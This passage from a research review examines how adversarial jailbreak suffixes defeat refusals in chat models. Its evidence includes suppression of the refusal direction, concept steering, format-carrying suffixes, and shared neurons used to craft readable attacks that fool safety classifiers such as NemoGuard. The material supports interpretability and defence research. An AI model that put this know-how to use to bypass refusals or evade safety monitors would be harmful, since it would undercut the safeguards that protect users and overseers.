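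A better test, proposed earlier, would replace a successful suffix's displacement with a random vector of the same length and compare the refusals and the quality of the replies. None of the noise experiments above does this. The closest result comes from the experiment on image-and-text models described at the start, where a random shift almost never worked but an equally long shift along the jailbreak direction usually did.

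Vega and colleagues describe SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence based on the observation that successful jailbreaks usually fail after random edits to the prompt. An edited suffix probably disturbs the model about as much as the original, so if the size of the disturbance were what mattered, most edited suffixes should still work.

Even if GCG works by finding lucky noise, the particular direction of the disturbance matters, since most disturbances of the same size don't work. Luck could reasonably explain how a search might get started in a model whose refusals are fragile. If each random vector has a 4.6% chance of stopping a given refusal, at least one of 20 would succeed up to 61% of the time, and GCG tries far more than 20 candidates. Editing a lucky suffix would then amount to drawing again, and the new draw would usually fail.

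Luck on one request also doesn't explain why some suffixes work on many. The best of the 1,000 concept directions worked on 35 of 100 requests, and most did far worse. Zou and colleagues' shared suffix for Llama-2-7B worked on 84% of new requests. The models and scoring differ, but undirected noise would be unlikely to succeed so consistently.

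## Do successful suffixes scatter activations or push them in particular directions?

If successful suffixes act as undirected noise, they should shift activations in unrelated directions, but if they work through a specific mechanism, the shifts should have a component in common, such as a drop along the refusal direction.

The same suffixes could both scatter activations and push them in a shared direction. Suppose each of 100 suffixes lowers the refusal component by 5 and also adds a vector of length 20 in a random perpendicular direction. Any two of these displacements have a cosine similarity of about 0.06, so they look almost unrelated. In the average of all 100, the random parts shrink to a length of about 2 while the drop of 5 remains, so the average points mostly against the refusal direction. Averaging therefore reveals the shared push but hides how much the individual displacements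 vary.

### The refusal direction under a suffix

In the paper that introduced the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues compared one adversarial suffix with random suffixes of the same length. The adversarial suffix worked on many harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. It strongly suppressed the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, while the random suffixes had much less effect. The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. Random suffixes are just as unreadable, so unreadability alone can't explain the suppression, but the experiment covered only one adversarial suffix on one model.

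In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, with a different random seed each time, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for. This gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

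For each pair, they measured the activation at the end of the instruction, in the layer where the refusal direction has the most effect on behaviour. Let $a$ be the activation without the suffix, $a'$ the activation with it, and $v$ the refusal direction, scaled here to length 1. They split the displacement into two parts:

$$\text{push}=a\cdot v-a'\cdot v,\qquad \text{orthogonal shift}=\bigl\lVert (a'-a)+\text{push}\times v\bigr\rVert.$$

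The push is how far the suffix lowers the refusal component, and the orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the displacement. For example, if a displacement of length 5 lowers the refusal component by 3, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The three most successful suffixes on each model strongly reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction. The three least successful reduced it only slightly, although they came from the same search. To compare the two measurements across all pairs, Ball and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the log-odds of success as a weighted sum. They rescaled each measurement to a standard deviation of 1 so that the weights are comparable, and allowed for some requests being easier and some suffixes being stronger in general. The joint regression also included the refusal component before the suffix:

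| Model | Push alone | Orthogonal shift alone | Push, joint | Orthogonal shift, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.59 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | 0.08 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.56 | 2.54 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

On Qwen, a pair with average measurements has about a 3% chance of success. Increasing the push by one standard deviation raises this to about 39%, while increasing the orthogonal shift by one standard deviation raises it to about 4%. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a random displacement is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so if success depended on the size of the disturbance, the orthogonal shift should have been the better predictor.

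The push only partly explains whether a jailbreak succeeds. On Vicuna, it mattered less than the request's refusal component before the suffix was added, and requests with a strong refusal component were much harder to jailbreak. The three measurements and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, where few suffixes transferred.

A low refusal component also doesn't show how the suffix lowered it. Korznikov and colleagues suggested that noise interferes with the early and middle layers as they build up the refusal. Such interference would leave the refusal component low by the layer where Ball and colleagues measured it, so they would have recorded it as a push in a particular direction. This explanation is less likely because the random and failed suffixes are nonsense too, yet they leave most of the refusal component in place.

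### What could the orthogonal shift be?

The orthogonal shift is a length, so we can't tell from it which of the thousands of perpendicular directions an activation moved in. If one suffix moves the activation 10 units in a perpendicular direction associated with writing a list, and another moves it 10 units in a random perpendicular direction, both have an orthogonal shift of 10. The shift could therefore be noise or structure that nobody has identified.

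Considered alone, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success on all four models, though only barely on Vicuna. This could be because a suffix that changes the refusal component a lot tends to change everything else too. When the joint regression controlled for the size of the push, the association became small on Qwen and negative on Vicuna and Llama 2.

The joint regression is also a rough test of dilution, in which a long orthogonal vector weakens the refusal signal through normalisation. Adding such a vector doesn't change the push, because Ball and colleagues measured the push without normalising for length. If dilution helps jailbreaks, a larger orthogonal shift should raise success among pairs with similar pushes. Dilution could be helping on Qwen and Llama 3.2, but not on the other two models, unless another effect outweighs it there.

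Even on Qwen, the effect of the orthogonal shift depended on the push. Its weight was about 1.2 for suffixes with a push one standard deviation below average and about −0.6 for those one standard deviation above. Ball and colleagues describe such interactions as mostly small and warn against reading much into their signs, but this one is three times as large as the average effect of the orthogonal shift on Qwen. Perhaps the orthogonal shift matters mainly when the push is too weak to stop the refusal.

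They also changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2 to reward one kind of displacement or the other, and tested the new suffixes on 20 requests. Rewarding the push raised average success from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% at the lowest setting, but success then fell steadily to 0.1% as the reward increased. A strong reward probably makes GCG worse at optimizing its original objective, so the decline doesn't prove that large shifts themselves reduce success. The gain from rewarding the orthogonal shift is uncertain too, because it amounts to 53 successes instead of 29 among 2,000 suffix-request pairs, which came from only 100 suffixes.

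A more informative measurement would average the perpendicular parts of many displacements as vectors, to see whether any shared structure remained.

Ball and colleagues also tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen, and the push again predicted success better than the orthogonal shift did. Suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, so the reverse test was uninformative. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* examined 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models and found that transfer depends on how similarly the two models represent benign prompts and how strong the jailbreak is on the first model. The effect of undirected noise shouldn't depend on that similarity, so the finding suggests that direction matters, but it covers jailbreaks in general rather than suffixes specifically.

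### Which concepts move?

Some of the displacement might correspond to recognisable concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each side, and the researchers subtracted one side's average activation from the other's. They used Faster-GCG, a variant of GCG, to find suffixes for 620 harmful requests on each of three chat models. They then averaged the activations at the last template token, just before the reply, separately for requests with and without the suffixes.

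The suffixes moved the average activation away from concepts such as refusing to help with bioweapons and towards their opposites. The largest change in cosine similarity was 0.20 on Qwen3-8B and about 0.15 on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each request had its own suffix, so undirected noise should have mostly cancelled out in these averages. The shift occurred before the model wrote anything, so it can't be a reaction to harmful text in the reply.

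The published rankings list only the ten largest shifts for each model and set of requests, so they don't show how many other concepts moved. The suffixes may have shifted a few safety concepts, or they may have shifted hundreds of concepts by nearly as much. On Qwen, the tenth largest shift was still 0.16, so the shifts don't drop sharply near the top of the list. The researchers also chose all 1,036 pairs for their relevance to safety, so it is unsurprising that safety concepts rank highest.

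The concept directions overlap heavily. On Qwen, six shared directions account for 64% of the variation across the whole set, so the ten shifts are not ten separate effects. A single shift along something like the refusal direction could move many concepts at once, including some with no obvious connection to refusal. Llama's top ten, for example, included shifts from inclusive to exclusive design and from guilt to innocence.

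The averages also include suffixes that failed. On the larger set of requests, attacks succeeded 38% of the time on Llama and 10% on Gemma, yet the largest shifts on the two models were about equal. The comparison did not include random suffixes, so any nonsense at the end of a request might cause some of the shift.

The steering experiment is more informative. For each model, Scherbakov and colleagues took the five concepts that had shifted most in a late layer. They left the suffix in the prompt and added a vector to the last template token that pointed back towards the safe side of one concept. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies, from 0 to 1, when the vector was a quarter or half as long as the activation:

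| Model | No steering | Concept, quarter | Random, quarter | Concept, half | Random, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.215 | 0.482 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which researchers restore what the suffix removed and leave the rest of the disturbance in place. If an activation starts at right angles to a concept direction, adding a vector along that direction a quarter as long as the activation raises the cosine similarity to about 0.24, slightly more than the suffixes' largest effect on Qwen. Steering of this size cut the harmfulness score by more than half, so the remaining disturbance apparently wasn't enough for most of these jailbreaks to work. Qwen refused at most 0.6% of ordinary instructions under the steering, so it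 wasn't simply refusing everything.

The test is approximate, because Scherbakov and colleagues didn't match the vector to the amount each suffix had removed. The effect was also much weaker on Llama and almost absent on Gemma, although few attacks on Gemma had succeeded in the first place.

### Independent attacks on the same neurons

If suffixes only needed to produce noise, we would not expect independent searches to target the same neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) examined GCG attacks on four safety classifiers from the BERT family, which are fairly small models that label text instead of writing it. It traced the attacks with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. The adversarial signal formed in the early feed-forward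 blocks at the suffix tokens, and attention then carried it to other tokens.

The independently optimised attacks converged on a small set of neurons. The researchers worked out what these neurons respond to and used this to write readable attacks, which also worked against NemoGuard, a family of safety monitors about ten times as large. Readable text is unlikely to recreate the noise of a gibberish suffix, so the neurons' specific responses better explain why the attacks work, at least for these classifiers.

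Chat models may behave differently. In a BERT-type model, every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so a suffix can change the activations of the text before it. An attack on a classifier also only has to change one label, and a few misleading cues may be enough. A jailbreak has to get a chat model to stop refusing and then write a long answer that stays on topic, so it has to leave more of the model's processing intact. We would need a similar search for shared neurons in a chat model, with random suffixes as a control, to know whether the result carries over.

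### Suffixes that carry a format

A nonsense suffix can also have a recognisable meaning for a chat model. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared two sets of 1,000 harmless requests, one with answers written as poems and the other with answers organised point by point. For each set, they searched for one suffix that made the model produce those answers. Their method, unlike GCG, adjusts the suffix as a list of continuous vectors and then replaces each vector with the nearest real token.

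They tested the resulting suffixes on 500 other harmless requests and 520 harmful ones, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Format of the suffix | Harmless answers in that format | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Points | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Points | 88.4% | 88.3% |

On Llama 2, the two suffixes controlled the format of harmless answers about equally well, but only the one that produces a series of points caused jailbreaks. Both came from the same kind of search on the same model, so the difference probably comes from the formats they produce. Models often give instructions as a series of points, which may be why that format leads towards a harmful answer more easily than a poem does.

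The point-by-point format weakened refusal even without a suffix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless requests and answers, then tested it on harmful requests. The attack success rate was 72.7% after training on point-by-point answers, 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on ordinary answers. Fine-tuning changes a model more permanently than a suffix does, but here the prompts contained no strange text that could have caused noise.

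Zhao and colleagues also ran the search in the opposite direction, optimising suffixes on harmful requests and then attaching them to harmless ones. One suffix made of real tokens jailbroke Llama 2 on 77.8% of harmful requests and produced bullet points in 78.6% of harmless answers. Two others led to answers in the style of a BASIC program or answers full of repetition, but these suffixes consisted of vectors that don't correspond to any tokens. They found no recognisable feature in some suffixes, and note that these may have none or may have one that people can't recognise. The results show that a nonsense suffix can act as an instruction, but they don't show that most GCG suffixes do.

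Their one measurement on GCG compares the model's final activation after a request followed by a suffix with its final activation after each alone. With a suffix of 20 exclamation marks, the combined activation had a correlation of 0.99 with the request's and 0.01 with the suffix's. With GCG suffixes, the correlations were 0.57 with the request's and 0.73 with the suffix's. GCG suffixes therefore strongly influence the final activation, as we would expect from Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that these suffixes dominate attention to the template. Strong but meaningless activations could also produce a high correlation, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the influence is noise.

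### Do fluent jailbreaks work in the same way?

Fluent jailbreaks may achieve a similar result in other ways. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal direction to individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used jailbreaks from AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example exchanges in the prompt. But they pooled these with GCG suffixes, so the results don't describe fluent jailbreaks separately. Out of about 10,000 attempts, they kept 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak.

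The jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal from about 20 heads, mostly in the first four layers, and strengthened it from another 17 to 19, mostly in the middle layers. In the middle layers, the average signal strength was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests on Llama 2 and 72% on Llama 3. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models still register the request as harmful. But positive and negative signals count the same in this average, so noise could also contribute to it.

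The two groups of heads are also weaker evidence against noise than they seem. Noise would raise the signal in some heads and lower it in others, so sorting the heads by the direction of the change would produce two such groups. The suppressed heads were concentrated in the same early layers in both models, which is more convincing evidence.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Yin and colleagues pushed the outputs of eight of the suppressed heads against the refusal direction, and the attack success rate rose from about zero to 95.0% on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. The same intervention on about 20 randomly chosen heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%. A small, targeted change is enough to stop most refusals, although Yin and colleagues don't claim that all real attacks work this way.

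Their detector provides more relevant evidence about fluent jailbreaks. It uses the harmfulness signals that remain inside a model and needs no training. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks in ordinary language, the detector scored 0.907 out of 1 at recognising harmful prompts with Qwen-7B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.483. Qwen evidently still had information about the harmfulness of many requests that it didn't refuse.

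Different types of jailbreak probably change activations in different ways. That would explain a result from Kirch and colleagues. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* found that probes trained to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed transferred poorly to new attack methods. It also found that interventions based on nonlinear probes changed the models' compliance more reliably than those based on linear probes. The refusal direction is therefore unlikely to fully explain jailbreaks, even if it explains much of the success of GCG suffixes.

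This is compatible with the earlier finding in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that GCG and fluent jailbreaks shift activations partly in the same direction. A suffix could lower the refusal component by drawing attention away from the request, while a role-play prompt could lower it by presenting the request as part of a story. The two activations would share that shift, but a probe that had learned to recognise the story would do little to detect the suffix.

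### What patterned interference could still explain

We would also expect coordinated interference to produce a shared push along the refusal direction. Suppose a suffix activates 500 unrelated features at a strength of 1, and each overlaps the refusal direction by −0.01. Together they lower the refusal component by 5. If the features are otherwise nearly perpendicular to one another, the total displacement has a length of about 22, and almost all of it is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

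This is nearly the same displacement as in the example at the start of the section, but here the perpendicular part consists of the same features that produce the push. Another suffix could get the same result with 500 other features, so the perpendicular parts would cancel in an average even though each was necessary. Their cancellation would therefore not prove that they were useless noise.

Patterned interference could also explain why the direction that separates working suffixes from similar nonsense in *Between the Bars* can steer a model towards harmful answers. It seems a weaker explanation for suffixes that produce bullet points, or for neurons whose responses people can turn into readable attacks, because those effects seem to depend on a few meaningful features instead of many accidental overlaps. Different suffixes may work in different ways, and one suffix may rely on both meaningful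 features and accidental overlaps.

None of these studies measured how the features that a suffix activates overlap with the refusal direction. Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that a working suffix activates and estimate how much each contributes to the push along that direction. If most of the push comes from a few features related to refusal, instructions or answer formats, the suffix has a fairly direct mechanism. If it is the sum of hundreds of tiny contributions from unrelated features, and removing those features restores refusal, interference would be the better explanation.
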